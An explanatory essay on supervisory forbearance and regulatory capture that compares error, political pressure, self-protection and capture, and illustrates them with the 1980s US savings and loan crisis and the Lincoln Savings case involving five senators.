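# Supervisory forbearance and capture in continuous oversight relationships

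## Ongoing supervision, forbearance and capture: what the terms mean

Ongoing supervision is a form of regulation in which officials have continuing access to a company's private information and discretion over when to act on it. Governments use it mainly for banks and nuclear power plants, and in part for aircraft makers. In these industries, one company's failure can hurt many people who had no say in running it. Officials often learn of a problem long before the public does, and because the law lets them choose when to respond, they can leave it alone for years.

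*Forbearance* is a supervisor's choice, on a particular occasion, not to enforce a rule or act on a known problem, sometimes in the hope that the problem will resolve itself. That choice may be wise. *Capture* is a lasting bias in a supervisor's decisions toward the interests of the supervised company over the public's. It is one of several possible explanations for forbearance, though critics of an agency often treat the two as the same thing.

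### How supervision differs from licensing and inspection

A supervisor oversees a company continuously, whereas a licensing authority decides once whether a drug or reactor design meets the standard, and a restaurant inspector visits from time to time with a checklist. Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* describes supervision as information gathering combined with discretionary authority, and traces it to the oversight of banks. Bank supervisors can read internal risk assessments, question employees at any level and look at new products before they reach the market. If they dislike what they find, they can offer informal advice, demand a change, delay a launch, begin formal enforcement or take no action for the time being.

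Supervisors' usual tool is the *supervisory finding*, a written notice that a company must correct a stated weakness. Unlike a fine, a finding gives the company time to fix the problem, and the supervisor judges whether the fix is good enough.

Many agencies assign staff to a single company. A *resident inspector* (the nuclear term) or *resident examiner* (the banking one) works permanently at the company's site and gets to know its systems and people better than a visitor could. In a *horizontal review*, a team not tied to any one company examines a single issue across several of them, with less knowledge of each than a resident would have. Under *delegation*, a regulator lets a company's own employees carry out checks on the regulator's behalf, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does with aircraft makers. AI companies have recently begun to host *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who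 work inside the company with access close to that of an employee.

Legislators give supervisors so much discretion partly because a fixed rule requires its drafters to know in advance what the danger will look like, and in a complicated industry they don't. Supervisors can adjust as they learn. They can also respond in proportion, with a warning for a sloppy report and something worse for a concealed loss. Discretion encourages cooperation too, because a company that expects lighter treatment for candour has a reason to be candid. But this also gives supervisors a constant reason to be lenient, since companies treated harshly may share less information later. Wills counts deference to industry among the drawbacks of supervision, and thinks the risk is greatest where companies pay far better than the government does.

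Legislators sometimes take back discretion from supervisors. For example, *prompt corrective action*, a US rule from 1991, requires bank supervisors to take set steps when a bank's capital (roughly, what it owns minus what it owes) falls below set levels.

### What capture is, and how it works

The economist George Stigler gave the theory of capture its best-known form in 1971. In his account, an industry acquires regulation for itself, and the regulation then works mainly for the industry's benefit. This happens because firms and customers have unequal stakes. Engstrom (2013) describes the classic account as one of concentrated and diffuse costs and benefits. For example, a rule that keeps new firms out of trucking may be worth a fortune to each existing firm but cost each customer pennies, so the firms lobby and the customers don't.

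Stigler's industries wanted more regulation to shut out competitors, whereas a supervised bank usually wants less. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) calls this second pattern corrosive capture, in which firms get rules, or enforcement of rules, weaker than the legislation intended. Capture can occur without forbearance, as when a regulator strictly enforces a licensing rule whose real use is to protect existing firms. Forbearance can also occur without capture. *Conditional Forbearance as an Alternative to Capture* (Gordon and Hafer, 2014), a study of coal mine safety, points out that regulators answer to political superiors and may change their behaviour when those superiors, or their goals, change. *Regulation and Supervision* (Kane, 2008) similarly traces poor bank supervision to governments' own schemes for steering credit, which give supervisors conflicting incentives.

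*Material capture* works through money, jobs, fees or political favour. The channel that gets the most attention is the *revolving door*, the movement of staff between a supervisor and the companies it supervises. Fees matter where companies can choose their supervisor, because a strict agency may lose companies that pay its fees. American banks have some choice of this kind, since they can change their legal form. Material capture also includes threats, as when an official wants to act but holds back for fear of a lawsuit or of the company's friends in the legislature.

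*Cultural capture* works through shared outlook, respect and daily contact, without any payment. The term comes from James Kwak, whose evidence is from financial regulation. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) divides it into group identity, where officials come to see company staff as people like themselves; relationship networks, where they know the staff personally; and status, where they look up to them. Officials may be unaware of it.

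The idea that time alone produces this tilt dates back to at least 1892, when the lawyer Richard Olney wrote a letter advising a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator. Olney argued that the older the commission grew, the more it would take the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since, but Carpenter and Moss sensibly object that it is only a forecast by an interested party, not evidence of what the commission later did.

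Their definition of capture is stricter than the one given above. They require that the tilt come about "by the intent and action of the industry itself", and they apply the same condition to cultural capture. This guards against alleging capture whenever a company benefits from a decision, but it fits resident examiners badly. The agency itself arranges their daily contact with the bank, and an examiner's sympathy for the bank may grow without anyone there having planned it. The public loses as much as if the bank had planned it. It seems better to treat the company's efforts as important evidence about the cause of a tilt, and to accept that some cultural capture happens without anyone intending it.

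### When waiting is the right choice

A bank may be short of capital only temporarily, such as after one bad quarter, and closing it is expensive and hard to reverse. Bhattacharya, Boot and Thakor (1995), in *The Economics of Bank Regulation*, survey several formal models of the closure decision. The models disagree, largely because they differ in whose costs they include. Acharya and Dreyfus look for the rule that costs the government guarantor least and find that forbearance is never best. Fries, Mella-Barral and Perraudin add bankruptcy costs and the chance that new capital arrives, and find that forbearance is sometimes best. Mailath and Mester include the services that a community loses when its bank closes, and do not arrive at a simple rule of closing every insolvent bank and leaving every solvent one open.

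Supervisory action can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. *Reputational Contagion and Optimal Regulatory Forbearance* (Morrison and White, 2013) models depositors who cannot judge banks and rely on the supervisor to screen out the bad ones. When the supervisor closes a bank, depositors learn that the screening was worse than they had thought. They withdraw money from other banks under the same supervisor, even banks that share no loans or investments with the closed one, and sound banks may fail. Quietly leaving the weak bank open wastes resources but can prevent these other failures.

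Morrison and White argue that secret forbearance helps only when a supervisor's reputation is neither strong nor very weak. A supervisor with a strong reputation can withstand a bank closure, while one with a very weak reputation screens so badly that the banks are not worth saving. Even between these extremes, depositors who expect secret forbearance are warier of putting money in banks to begin with. Morrison and White cite Britain's Northern Rock, which suffered a run after the Bank of England publicly announced emergency funding, and HBOS and RBS, which received secret loans and had no run. Three cases are too few to prove the mechanism, but it is believable. Mazumdar (1997), in *Regulatory Monitoring, Closure Costs and Bank Moral Hazard Behavior*, uses a different argument to reach a related warning that continuous monitoring and early closure may make banks take more risk if shareholders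 face a penalty when a bank closes.

Another argument for forbearance is that it preserves cooperation, because a company that is penalized for every fault it admits will admit fewer. This argument is probably the hardest to check. Nobody can observe the information that a stricter supervisor would have lost, so supervisors can always use it as an excuse for forbearance.

### Why a supervisor waits too long: an example

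A supervisor with no tie to the company can still wait when society would be better off with action. Take some invented numbers. A supervisor finds a serious weakness at a bank. Acting now costs society 10. If the supervisor waits, the problem clears up at no cost with probability 0.6, and grows into a loss of 40 with probability 0.4. The average cost of waiting is

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 40 = 16,

which is more than 10, so society should want action.

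The supervisor personally faces different harms. Acting means a fight with the bank's lawyers, complaints to legislators and questions about why nobody noticed sooner, which we can count as a harm of 5. If waiting ends badly, the supervisor suffers a harm of only 8, because many people will share the blame and the supervisor may have changed jobs by then. With a 0.4 chance of that outcome, the average personal harm from waiting is 0.4 × 8 = 3.2, so the supervisor waits because this is less than 5.

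The supervisor bears half of society's loss from acting (5 out of 10) but only a fifth of its loss from disaster (8 out of 40). If *p* is the probability that the problem grows, society should want action once 40*p* exceeds 10, or *p* exceeds 0.25. The supervisor acts only once 8*p* exceeds 5, or *p* exceeds 0.625. Between those two thresholds, even a well-informed official who has taken nothing from anybody will wait too long. A long relationship can make this worse. After a year of waiting, a supervisor who acts must also explain the delay. If that raises the supervisor's personal loss from acting from 5 to 7, the threshold rises to 0.875.

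Different kinds of capture would change different parts of this calculation. The hope of a job at the bank raises the examiner's personal cost of acting. Cultural capture lowers the examiner's estimate of *p*, the chance of disaster. An examiner who has come to trust the bank's managers may put *p* at 0.2 when it is really 0.4. Waiting then seems to cost society 0.2 × 40 = 8, less than the 10 for acting, so even an examiner who cares only about the public will wait.

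### Boot and Thakor's model of reputation

In 1993 the economists Arnoud Boot and Anjan Thakor built a formal model around one of these personal consequences, the damage to a supervisor's reputation for competence. Bhattacharya and colleagues, including Boot and Thakor, summarise the model.

The model has two periods. In each, the insiders who run a bank mostly on borrowed money choose how risky its investments will be. Insurance covers all the deposits, so depositors have no reason to watch the bank. The insiders keep the gains from risky investments but leave much of the losses to the insurer. The supervisor can monitor the bank's first choice of risk and order a change if it is a bad one. After the first results are in, the supervisor also decides how low the bank's capital may fall before the bank must close.

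A bank with very little capital has little of its own to lose, and in the second period it will choose a gamble that loses money on average. It is socially best for the supervisor to close the bank once its capital falls to the level at which it would prefer that gamble. But the supervisor also wants others to think well of its monitoring. They cannot observe the monitoring directly, and they see a closure as a sign that the supervisor missed something in the first period. The supervisor therefore sets the capital threshold for closure too low and keeps open some banks that it should close. The bank's insiders foresee this leniency and take more risk from the start, so some of the damage occurs before any bank is failing.

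In this model, self-interest alone produces forbearance, including harmful forbearance, without any company influencing anyone. The result depends on how outsiders interpret a closure. If they took a prompt closure as proof of skill, the incentive would weaken or might even reverse. The model also doesn't show how large the effect is in practice. Looking back in *Bank regulation and banking stability* (2014), Boot and Thakor note that supervisors now have more tools for dealing with distressed banks, which they think complicates keeping the conflict between supervisors and taxpayers small.

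Morrison and White contrast their supervisor, who conceals a failure in order to protect other banks, with Boot and Thakor's, who does so for selfish reasons. The two would look the same from outside.

### What evidence would separate capture from other causes

Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to provide a model of the public interest that critics could show to be wrong. They also ask for evidence that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's, and that the industry acted deliberately in a way that could plausibly have caused an appreciable part of the shift. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that the goals written into statutes might serve as the model of the public interest. That is workable for supervisors because their statutes usually name a goal such as safety or soundness.

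Stigler required much less evidence and inferred a regulation's purpose from who gained by it. This method is flawed because, as the economist Roger Noll pointed out, every regulation moves money around, so a search for winners always succeeds. Agreement between a supervisor and a company also proves little, Carpenter argues in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, because the interests of industry and the public sometimes coincide. The full standard is very hard to meet. Carpenter and Moss think the now abolished Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline business, comes closest, but even there they find the industry's part hard to prove. They concede that they may miss some real capture.

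For a supervisor who knew of a problem and waited, the rival explanations should leave different traces.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Error | Officials lacked a key fact or misread it. Their mistakes run in both directions, too harsh as well as too lenient. |
| Understaffing | Backlogs and missed checks at all the agency's companies, including those with no influence. |
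| Weak legal powers | Officials tried to act and found no authority to do so. Agencies with stronger powers acted on similar facts. |
| Political pressure | The delay follows instructions or threats from legislators or agency heads. |
| Self-protection | Delay is longest where action would expose the same officials' earlier misjudgement. |
| Justified forbearance | Officials recorded their reasons at the time, set a date or condition for acting, and kept to it. |
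| Capture | Officials had the facts, the staff and the power, and still leaned the company's way again and again. Jobs, favours or close contact came before the leaning. |

These causes can overlap. Political pressure that the company arranged is a form of material capture. An understaffed agency has to rely on the company's analysis, and its officials may come to share the company's view of the risk. Cultural capture is especially easy to mistake for error because the captured official sincerely misjudges the danger, and one misjudgement isn't enough to distinguish the two. A run of misjudgements that all favour the company is stronger evidence of capture. A comparison with officials who had the same facts but no tie to the company, such as a horizontal review team or a newly arrived examiner, is better still. If they wanted to act and the resident staff did not, lack of information is a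 poor explanation for the delay.

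## Insolvent savings and loans that were allowed to stay open, 1981–1989

A savings and loan association, or thrift, was an American lender that took savings deposits and put most of the money into home mortgages. In 1980 about 4,000 federally insured thrifts held $604 billion of assets. Over the next two years hundreds of them became insolvent. With the support of Congress and the White House, their supervisors chose to keep most of the insolvent thrifts open, and rewrote the accounting rules so that many looked sound. Forbearance was the declared policy, and economists have since tried to estimate its cost.

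The Federal Home Loan Bank Board (the Bank Board) supervised thrifts. It chartered them, wrote their rules and controlled their insurer, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), which repaid depositors when a thrift failed. Twelve regional Home Loan Banks handled day-to-day supervision, and the thrifts in each region owned the bank that supervised them. The Bank Board was also responsible for promoting the industry. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, objected to this conflict in *Troubled Financial Institutions* (1989).

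### How the industry became insolvent

A thrift's mortgages paid a fixed rate for many years, while its depositors could withdraw their money at short notice. This worked as long as interest rates stayed low. In October 1979 the Federal Reserve set out to reduce inflation, and rates rose sharply. The rate on three-month Treasury bills peaked at 16.30 percent in May 1981. Thrifts had to pay depositors close to the market rate or lose them, while their old mortgages still earned the old rates. The industry earned $781 million in 1980, then lost $4.6 billion in 1981 and $4.1 billion in 1982.

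The thrift industry was in worse financial condition than it reported. *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a later history by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, gives the example of a $100,000 mortgage paying 8 percent. At the interest rates of the time, a buyer might have paid only $80,000 for it. But the borrower was still paying every month, so the thrift could keep it on the books at $100,000 and show no loss until it sold the loan.

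At the end of 1982, 415 thrifts with $220 billion of assets had negative tangible capital, which excludes goodwill and other assets that can't be sold separately, even on the reported figures. A national commission estimated in 1993 that closing these thrifts in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, but the FSLIC had only $6.3 billion in reserves. The whole crisis eventually cost about $160 billion, most of it public money.

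Delay explains only part of the gap between $25 billion and $160 billion. The lower figure rests on the commission's assumption that the insolvent thrifts owed 10 percent more than their tangible assets. The final bill also covers thrifts that were solvent in 1983 or did not yet exist. And the initial losses may have been much larger than $25 billion. *The Cost of Buying Time* (Thomson 1993) cites an estimate by the economist Edward Kane that the FSLIC's hidden losses had reached $100 billion as early as 1982, a figure that Richard Pratt, a former chairman of the Bank Board, later supported before Congress.

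On any of these figures, the FSLIC could not afford to close the failed thrifts without money from Congress, which the Reagan administration did not want to request. A cabinet council under the Treasury secretary, Donald Regan, opposed spending any cash, and the Treasury and the budget office urged the Bank Board to use promissory notes, which did not immediately add to the deficit. Many officials also thought that the insolvencies existed only on paper and would disappear when interest rates fell. Roger Mehle, an assistant Treasury secretary, testified to that effect when a failed thrift sued the Bank Board, although he said he was speaking as a private citizen.

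### How the accounts made insolvent thrifts look solvent

The Bank Board began by lowering the minimum capital requirement from 5 percent of insured deposits to 4 percent in November 1980, and to 3 percent in January 1982. Two older rules weakened the requirement further. A new thrift had 20 years to build up to the full minimum, and any thrift could calculate it on its average deposits over the past five years, so a thrift could grow fast with very little capital. According to the FDIC, owners who put $2 million into a new thrift could have $1.3 billion of assets by the end of its first year.

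The Board also widened the definition of capital. From September 1981, a thrift that sold old mortgages at a loss could spread the loss over ten years. If a thrift sold a loan for 80 that its books carried at 100, ordinary accounting would deduct the loss of 20 from its capital at once. The Board's rules let the thrift deduct 2 a year and list the rest of the loss as an asset.

The FSLIC, which insured thrifts' deposits, also helped weak and insolvent thrifts stay open by buying certificates from them. It usually paid with its own promissory notes, and the thrifts counted the certificates as capital. The Board introduced "income capital certificates" in 1981, and Congress authorised the similar "net worth certificates" in 1982. GAO's *Thrift Industry* (1987) quotes a Home Loan Bank publication explaining that thrifts could use the notes to reach the required minimum capital and so hold off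 a takeover by the FSLIC.

Goodwill made the largest difference. It is normally what a buyer pays for a firm beyond the value of its assets minus its debts, because of loyal customers or good locations. Suppose that a thrift takes over a failed one with a single mortgage, nominally 100 but worth 80, and deposits of 100. It pays nothing, but takes on a shortfall of 20, and enters this 20 in its books as an asset, goodwill. Two things then happen in its accounts:

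- As the borrower repays the full 100, the buyer records the extra 20 as income, at about 2 a year for ten years.
- The buyer writes off the goodwill as an expense. Until July 1982 the Board gave it ten years, so the expense was also 2 a year and cancelled the income. After that date it could take up to 40 years, at 0.5 a year.

Under the second change, the buyer of a bankrupt firm would report a profit of 1.5 a year for ten years, followed by 30 years of expense with no matching income. The Board took the 40-year limit from ordinary accounting standards, which it adopted where they were laxer than its own. Between June 1982 and December 1983, the industry's goodwill rose from $7.9 billion to $22 billion, which was 67 percent of its regulatory capital.

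Finally, in November 1982, the Board let thrifts count as capital the increase in the market value of their offices, called "appraised equity capital". This was the most realistic of the additions, since the buildings often had gained value. But thrifts could record these gains without also recording the fall in the market value of their mortgages.

The invented thrift below uses three of these devices.

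| | Tangible assets only | Regulatory accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Loans, cash and buildings | 95 | 95 |
| Goodwill | – | 4 |
| Losses not yet deducted | – | 3 |
| Promissory note from the FSLIC | – | 1 |
| Total assets | 95 | 103 |
| Insured deposits | 100 | 100 |
| Capital | −5 | 3 |

This thrift owes 5 more than it has, yet it meets the 3 percent requirement exactly. Real thrifts were similar. GAO found that among thrifts insolvent under ordinary accounting rules at the end of 1982, tangible capital averaged −7.48 percent of assets. Goodwill added 4.11 percentage points, deferred losses 3.86, certificates 0.43 and appraised buildings 0.23, which brought their average regulatory capital to about 1.2 percent.

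The new rules also restricted the Bank Board, because it based enforcement on regulatory capital. At the end of 1984, 695 thrifts with $360 billion of assets were insolvent by tangible capital. Only 71, with $14.8 billion of assets, were insolvent by regulatory capital, and the FSLIC lacked the money to close even those.

### The gamble of an insolvent thrift

An insolvent thrift that stays open has a reason to take bad bets. Take the thrift in the table, with real assets of 95 and insured deposits of 100. If the FSLIC closes it today, the owners get nothing and the FSLIC loses 5. Suppose that the managers can instead put everything into a property project that pays 120 with probability 0.3 and 60 with probability 0.7. The average payoff is

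0.3 × 120 + 0.7 × 60 = 78,

which is 17 less than the thrift has now. Nobody would make this bet with their own money.

If the project pays 120, the owners repay the depositors and keep 20. If it pays 60, they are no worse off than if the thrift had closed. They therefore expect to gain 0.3 × 20 = 6 instead of nothing. The FSLIC gets none of the gain and must cover a shortfall of 40 if the project fails, so its expected loss rises by 23, from 5 to 0.7 × 40 = 28. Of that increase, 6 goes to the owners and 17 is wasted.

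Capital normally discourages this kind of bet. If the thrift had assets of 115 and could make the same bet in proportion, its owners would have 15 by doing nothing and expect only about 13.6 from betting. An insolvent thrift can also fund a bigger bet by offering insured depositors slightly more interest. Brumbaugh, Carron and Litan (1989) wrote in *Cleaning Up the Depository Institutions Mess* that insolvent thrifts had an incentive to "bet the bank" every day.

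Congress made such bets easier with laws in 1980 and 1982 that raised the insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000 per account and let thrifts make riskier loans, including loans to property developers for the full appraised value of a project. The industry's assets grew by 56 percent in the three years to the end of 1985. The thrifts that failed later in the decade more than doubled in size between 1982 and 1985, according to Thomson. Insolvent thrifts also hurt their competitors. In 1987 solvent thrifts in Texas, where many of the insolvent ones were, had to pay depositors half a percentage point more in interest than thrifts elsewhere.

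It is less certain how many insolvent thrifts gambled. The economists George Benston and Mike Carhill argued that many troubled thrifts avoided excessive risk. That is believable, since managers are influenced by their reputations and habits as well as their shares. But in 1987 Bank Board officials told GAO that almost all the remaining troubled thrifts suffered from bad loans and investments and no longer from high interest rates. Lending had gone badly wrong in the meantime, and fraud accounts for only about a tenth of the cost of closing the failed thrifts.

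### What the supervisors knew, and why they waited

The Bank Board's leaders knew early on that much of the industry was insolvent, and they had written the rules that hid the insolvency. They knew less about what individual thrifts were doing with their new freedom, because their examiners were few and badly paid. In 1984 the average Board examiner earned $24,775, against $32,505 at the FDIC, and thrifts often hired away the experienced ones. Examiners checked compliance with rules more than the quality of loans, and until 1987 they had no authority to classify a loan by how likely the borrower was to repay it. They reported to Washington, while the people who could act on their findings worked for the regional Home Loan Banks and sometimes got the reports months late. In the Southwest, the regional bank's move from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983 cut examinations by a third, which later gave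 economists a way to measure the effect of supervision.

The reasons for leaving insolvent thrifts open changed over the decade. GAO considered the original decision to wait "not unreasonable", because interest rates tend to move in cycles and falling rates are the best remedy for losses caused by high ones. Falling rates do not repair bad loans to developers, and by the time such loans caused most of the losses, the FSLIC was itself insolvent. In early 1987 its liabilities exceeded its assets by an estimated $3 billion to $7 billion, and it had less than $1 billion in cash and short-term securities to back about $900 billion of deposits. That February the Bank Board announced that it was unlikely to act against a thrift with capital between 0.5 and 3 percent if the thrift met certain conditions. GAO concluded that forbearance had become necessary.

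Political pressure mattered too. In 1984 the Board realised that some fast-growing thrifts were abusing their new powers, and began to limit their growth and tighten the accounting rules. The industry, the administration and influential members of Congress fought these measures, and five senators later met regulators about one thrift, Lincoln Savings. Congress gave the FSLIC $10.8 billion in 1987, far too little. At the end of 1988 about 350 insolvent thrifts were still open, and GAO called the hope that they would recover "futile and costly". In August 1989 Congress provided $50 billion and replaced the Board and the FSLIC. Two years later it adopted prompt corrective action to limit future forbearance.

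*How Incentive-Incompatible Deposit-Insurance Funds Fail* (Kane 1989) attributes the delay to officials' career incentives. An official who reveals that an insurance fund is insolvent gets blamed for it, whereas one who conceals the insolvency for a few years may make a "reputationally clean getaway" to a better job and leave the problem to a successor. So officials relax capital rules when the fund most requires strict ones. Kane considers forbearance mainly a cover-up, but does not think it requires unusually dishonest officials.

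Kane's evidence comes from two smaller state insurance funds that collapsed in 1985, in Ohio and Maryland. Ohio's largest privately insured thrift, Home State Savings, had lent heavily to one securities firm. State examiners noticed this in 1980, when losses were still small, and recommended strong and immediate action. Successive heads of the state agency settled for agreements that Home State ignored, and they kept approving new branches. The insurance fund approved every dividend Home State asked to pay its owners. Home State eventually lost about $145 million on the securities firm, more than the fund could cover. Examiners in Maryland also found irregularities at several large thrifts, but the thrifts continued to grow.

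This is good evidence that senior officials had the facts and rejected their staff's advice. It is weaker evidence about motive, because Kane infers the officials' concern for their careers from their actions. Officials who sincerely hoped the thrift would recover, or who had become too friendly with it, might have done the same. Kane also argues by analogy when he extends the Ohio case to the FSLIC.

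Still, Kane's account explains why the Bank Board neither published honest accounts nor stopped insolvent thrifts from growing in the early 1980s, which the other explanations leave out. Lack of money explains why the Board did not close these thrifts, but it could have taken the other two steps without money. Honest accounts would have exposed the FSLIC's insolvency along with the thrifts', which neither the Board nor the administration wanted.

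There are also signs of industry influence. Thrifts owned the regional banks, and one of their lobbyists later wrote that the industry had helped write the law on supervision and probably given itself too much protection. It's hard to say how much of the delay this influence caused, since the administration had its own reasons to avoid spending money.

### What the delay cost

DeGennaro and Thomson (1992), in *Capital Forbearance and Thrifts*, tested forbearance as a bet the government made with taxpayers' money. They started with all 996 insured thrifts that fell short of the capital standard at the end of 1979, a quarter of the industry, and dropped those that closed or merged in 1980, leaving 952. Starting with every weak thrift matters because a sample of only those that later failed would leave out the bets that paid off. An earlier study by Philip Bartholomew at the Congressional Budget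 Office, which put the cost of delay at up to $66 billion in 1990 dollars, had that flaw.

DeGennaro and Thomson estimated the market value of each thrift's assets and debts in December 1979. They treated most loans as a series of equal payments and discounted them at the current market rate. For example, a 12-year loan of $100 at 8 percent pays about $13.30 a year, and if the market rate is 12 percent, those payments are worth about $82. They then added the costs of administration and of selling buildings and equipment. Closing all the insolvent thrifts in the sample in 1980 would have cost $8.36 billion.

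By July 1992, when the study's follow-up ended, 361 of the 952 thrifts had closed on their own account, at an estimated cost of $49.7 billion. Discounted to June 1980 at Treasury interest rates, that cost was $20.34 billion, more than twice the estimated cost of acting promptly. Different assumptions about the loans' remaining terms raised the estimated cost of acting promptly to at most $14.71 billion.

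Several of their choices make delay look cheaper than it was. They assigned no cost to the 103 thrifts that merged into thrifts outside the sample that later failed, and they used official estimates of closing costs that had often proved too low. But their figure for administrative and legal costs in 1980, half a percent of assets, seems very small for closing hundreds of thrifts at once. The 952 thrifts held about $140 billion of assets. At 9 percent, a rate that other economists have used for the later 1980s, closing them promptly would have cost about $20 billion, and the measured saving would almost disappear. The true rate was probably lower, because these thrifts had not yet had years to deteriorate. Delay probably did lose money, but the estimate of "more than twice" is uncertain.

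The economist Lawrence White, who had served on the Bank Board, argued that by 1986 it was too late for the FSLIC to reduce its losses by much. Kane and Yu (1994) tested this in *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Tab for the FSLIC*. They estimated the market value of thrifts' assets and debts from the reports that every insured thrift filed between 1985 and 1989. To do this, they divided the assets and debts into 16 categories, and most of these into eight maturity bands. When a thrift's debts exceeded its assets, they treated the shortfall as capital that the taxpayer was supplying for free. They set the annual cost of that capital at 20 percent, the return a private investor in such a risky firm might demand.

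The last column below shows what it would have cost to settle everything at the end of each year. It adds the shortfall, selling costs of 9 percent of assets, the cost of that year's actual closures, and the unpaid charges since 1985.

| End of year | Insolvent thrifts | Shortfall ($ billion) | Cost of settling everything ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1,073 | 31.8 | 85 |
| 1986 | 1,194 | 45.5 | 118 |
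| 1987 | 868 | 45.8 | 109 |
| 1988 | 705 | 50.7 | 155 |

On these assumptions, waiting from 1986 to 1987 produced a gain. That year 367 thrifts became solvent again, the only year in which recoveries outnumbered new insolvencies. Waiting until 1988 wiped out the gain and produced a net loss. Kane and Yu conclude that White was wrong and that forbearance was costly because the FSLIC hardly ever ended it while there was still a gain. When thrifts did recover, the profits went to their owners.

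Much of this depends on the 20 percent charge, which may be a fair price for the risk but which taxpayers never paid. Without it, the bill rises from about $111 billion in 1986 to about $127 billion in 1988, or 7 percent a year, which is close to ordinary interest. White's claim is therefore stronger than Kane and Yu suggest. It is also consistent with DeGennaro and Thomson's result, because if little could be saved after 1986, the expensive decisions came earlier. Brumbaugh and colleagues estimated that closing the 468 thrifts that were insolvent under ordinary accounting in 1986 would have cost only $22 billion, against $86 billion to $136 billion for the whole problem by early 1989. This seems to contradict White, but the $22 billion leaves out thrifts that were insolvent only by market value, and Kane and Yu found more than twice as many insolvent thrifts by that measure.

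The best argument for forbearance is that interest rates fell after 1982 and some thrifts recovered. GAO traced the 222 thrifts that were insolvent under ordinary accounting rules in December 1982. By September 1986, 65 were solvent again, 80 were still insolvent, and 77 had closed, merged or reorganised. Only 25 had fully recovered, with profits and capital above 3 percent. The 916 thrifts that had been barely solvent did better. Of these, 280 rose above 3 percent capital and 186 became insolvent. Benston and Carhill concluded from data for 1985 to 1989 that forbearance had been profitable for taxpayers, though most other studies contradict this.

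Forbearance had poor odds even as a bet on interest rates. When rates rise, a thrift is stuck with its old low-rate mortgages, but when rates fall, homeowners refinance and the thrift loses its highest-rate ones. *GAO's Thrift Industry (1986)* estimated that keeping 367 insolvent thrifts open for two more years would cost the FSLIC over $1.4 billion if rates stayed the same, and would save money only if they fell.

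Forbearance might have worked better under stricter conditions. The FDIC also gave net worth certificates and time to recover to the mutual savings banks it insured, which had lost money too when interest rates rose. Its programme was more successful, which the national commission of 1993 attributed partly to the FDIC's more limited use of accounting devices and to its restrictions on the savings banks' growth.

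## Lincoln Savings and the five senators: political pressure on supervisors

Regulators generally delayed closing insolvent thrifts because the thrifts' insurer could not afford to close them, but the delay at Lincoln Savings and Loan Association of Irvine, California, was a decision about that company in particular. In spring 1987, five US senators who had all received donations from Lincoln's owner, Charles Keating, met its regional supervisors to question their treatment of Lincoln. A few weeks later, in May, the supervisors recommended that the government seize Lincoln. The Bank Board in Washington refused and waited until April 1989 to do so. Lincoln's failure cost taxpayers over $2 billion.

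### What the examiners found in 1986

Keating's company, American Continental Corporation of Phoenix, bought Lincoln in 1984 and moved it from home loans into land, shares and high-risk bonds. In January 1985 the Bank Board, chaired by Edwin Gray, barred thrifts from putting more than 10 percent of their assets into "direct investments" without permission. These were property and shares that a thrift owned itself instead of lending against. Lincoln sued to overturn the rule.

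Examiners from the Federal Home Loan Bank of San Francisco, Lincoln's regional supervisor, arrived in March 1986 and stayed until October. William Seidman, chairman of the FDIC, described their findings to Congress in *Lincoln Savings and Loan Association of California* (1989). Lincoln had $1.2 billion of direct investments, about $600 million over the limit. It had also lent heavily against undeveloped land in Arizona without proper checks, and it lacked some records. Seidman asked his own staff how they would have reacted if Lincoln had been an FDIC bank. They said they would have sought an immediate cease-and-desist order, which legally obliges a company to stop a dangerous practice. Their judgement was easier to make because they knew Lincoln had failed, but the examiners had already found the $600 million breach in 1986.

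### Jobs, an appointment and "heat"

Keating first approached Gray directly, offering him a highly paid job in November 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big-Name Staff at Issue in Lincoln S&L Furor*. Gray refused, and later called the offer an attempt to "buy me out". Keating's lawyers hired the economist Alan Greenspan, then in private practice, to argue against the investment limit, and California's former savings and loan commissioner lobbied against it for American Continental. The head of the 1986 examination team later took a job at Lincoln. A company spokesman said that the examiner had come looking for work and that none of the hirings were political. The examiner's move is weak evidence that Keating had secured a lenient examination, since the team's report was severe.

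Keating had more success with an appointment to the Bank Board. The Reagan administration gave one of the board's three seats to Lee Henkel, who had borrowed from Lincoln. William Black, the San Francisco bank's general counsel and a fierce critic of everyone who helped Keating, tells the story in *We Were Regulators Once*. Black writes that Henkel formally withdrew from Lincoln's affairs but then proposed changing the investment rule, using language that Lincoln's own lawyers had drafted and that would have protected Lincoln from enforcement. Black exposed this, and Henkel resigned around the end of March 1987.

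Gray's reputation also came under attack. In December 1986 Senator Dennis DeConcini of Arizona sent an aide a memo about press reports of Gray's financial and ethical problems, and asked whether they could do anything to "bring heat". The aide later told the Senate Ethics Committee that she had advised him to stay out of it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senator Sought to 'Bring Heat' on Keating Foe*. Two months later Keating's lobbyist sent the fund-raiser for Senator Alan Cranston of California a draft legal motion to force Gray off the case. Keating's supporters described the examination as Gray's personal vendetta, but the San Francisco staff who ran it said Gray had never given them instructions about it.

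### The meetings of 2 and 9 April 1987

On 2 April Gray went to DeConcini's office, without staff, to meet DeConcini, Cranston, John Glenn of Ohio and John McCain of Arizona. Black, who was not there, writes that the senators proposed a bargain in which the Board would not enforce the investment rule against Lincoln, and Lincoln would make more home loans. The senators denied it. Gray told them he didn't know the details of the case and suggested they ask the San Francisco supervisors.

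A week later the four senators and Donald Riegle of Michigan met four officials from San Francisco, including Black, who took notes. AlterNet's *The Scandal That Nearly Destroyed John McCain* (2008) reprints his memo, which makes his account of the first meeting more believable. DeConcini opened by saying the supervisors might take actions that would injure a constituent. He said Lincoln was ready to put up to 55 percent of its assets into home loans, and suggested that the supervisors "grant them forbearance while the suit is pending". Cranston stayed only long enough to say he shared his colleagues' concern. McCain said he wanted no special favours for Lincoln, but he questioned the supervisors' property valuations. Glenn told them to charge Lincoln or "get off their backs".

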